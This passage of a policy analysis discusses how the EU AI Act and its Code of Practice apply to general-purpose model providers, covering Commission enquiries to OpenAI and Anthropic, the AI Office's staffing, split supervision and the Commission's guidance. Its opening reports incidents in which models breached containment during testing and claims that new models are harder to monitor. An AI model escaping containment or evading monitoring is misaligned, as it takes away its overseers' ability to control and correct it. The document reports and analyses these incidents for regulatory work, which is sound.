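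The Commission then sent requests to OpenAI and Anthropic about the summer's incidents, after finding the documents they had volunteered insufficient, according to Euronews reporting that Constantin cites. The Scientific Panel, a body of 60 independent experts, contributed questions. The Commission says in *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting* that it asked the companies to report every case in which a model had breached containment, whether the EU was affected, and what they had since changed in their risk assessments and safety practices. According to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, it also asked about reports that new models are becoming technically harder to monitor.

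These questions are about the providers' own agents and affect customers' products only indirectly, through the changes to risk assessment. If OpenAI concluded from the Hugging Face incident that its agents can escape a closed environment, it should also reconsider products in which customers rely on such an environment for protection.

Even the questions about containment may face a legal challenge. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raises doubts about whether the Act covers models that escape during testing, and lawyers whom Constantin cites argue that the Act's research exemption covers testing. The Commission can reply that Article 55 expressly covers systemic risks from a model's development. If the lawyers are right, the Commission would have a stronger legal basis for questioning how a provider assessed its customers' products than for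 questioning an accident in the provider's own laboratory.

### Whether anyone can check the answers

The final Code relies heavily on what a provider knows, which outsiders can't easily see. In an open letter that Uuk summarises, The Future Society and other groups complain that the most demanding obligations rest on "providers' self-declarations". They urge the EU to build the capacity to verify those declarations, for example by checking evaluation results.

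The AI Office can demand documents and test models to enforce the condition of knowledge. Cornelißen points out that it can also fine a provider for giving a false, incomplete or misleading answer, not only for breaking the underlying rule. This makes the condition stronger in practice than it is on paper. A provider that denies knowing about a customer's security agent takes a serious risk if its sales staff have discussed the agent by email.

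The AI Office has fewer people than it would need to use these powers widely. Its evaluation unit had 36 staff just before enforcement began, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). That would be little more than one person per provider if the unit had to deal with all of the 30 or so that received requests. Not all of those providers have models with systemic risk, and other bodies can help. By September, the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, was testing Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Still, officials can repeat only a small part of a large provider's testing, and will probably learn more by asking why the provider left out a particular kind of product.

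Responsibility for supervising products is also divided. For the Act's transparency rules and its bans on harmful practices, the AI Office supervises AI systems made by the same company as the underlying model, and systems that form part of very large online platforms or search engines. National authorities supervise most others (European Commission, *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*, 2026). If OpenAI's own chatbot manipulates its users, the AI Office can examine both the chatbot and the model. If the travel company's assistant does so, a national authority examines the assistant and the AI Office examines the model. Evidence that a model behaves badly in customers' products could then be scattered among many authorities, none of which sees the pattern.

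The AI Office's channel for downstream providers may help. A small firm can use it to report that a model provider never answered its questions about which tools the testers had used.

One case from 2026 supports industry's claim that other laws can deal with harmful products. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) reports that in January the Commission opened an investigation under the Digital Services Act into the social network X over Grok, the AI tool from its sister company xAI, after manipulated sexual images and possible child abuse material appeared on X. The Commission did not need the Code to do this. But it acted only after the images had spread, and a law on very large platforms would not have covered the same tool on a small website. Anyone who considered in advance how people might use an image generator on a social network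 could easily have foreseen this kind of misuse.

### Guidance since the Code

The Commission has begun to explain parts of the Code, though not yet the rule on integrations. Its most relevant publication, *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), covers Commitment 8, which deals with who manages systemic risk inside a company. A provider must assign four responsibilities: overseeing risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring the work, and providing assurance that the work is sound. The report adds a detailed checklist for assigning them. If one person clearly owns a risk, a provider will find it harder to argue that it did not "know" what its sales department knew.

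The report's method may matter even more. It interprets the Code much as lawyers interpret EU legislation, by the ordinary meaning of the words, their context and their purpose. It also applies the EU law principles of proportionality and *effet utile*, the latter of which favours readings that give a rule practical effect. An official who read Appendix 3.2 this way could argue that "known" should not be interpreted to reward a provider for deliberately avoiding information, since the rule would then achieve little. A provider could argue that having to search for every small product would be disproportionate. Together, these arguments would lead to something like a duty to know what a reasonable search would find, which is close to the foreseeability standard the drafters had dropped from the testing rule.

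Official statements also cover discrimination more readily than the Code's list of specified risks does. When the European Commission announced the start of enforcement, it said that providers of the most advanced models must address risks including threats to fundamental rights, weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and manipulation. The announcement cannot amend the Code, but it would make it awkward for a provider to dismiss discrimination in hiring tools without analysing it.

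More specific advice could come from the AI Act's Advisory Forum, which brings together commercial and non-commercial groups. According to Uuk, members discussed AI companions and AI agents as possible subjects for future work at the forum's November 2026 meeting. Advice on either would not tell providers which individual products to test, but it would make it very hard for them to claim later that they had not known about that kind of product.
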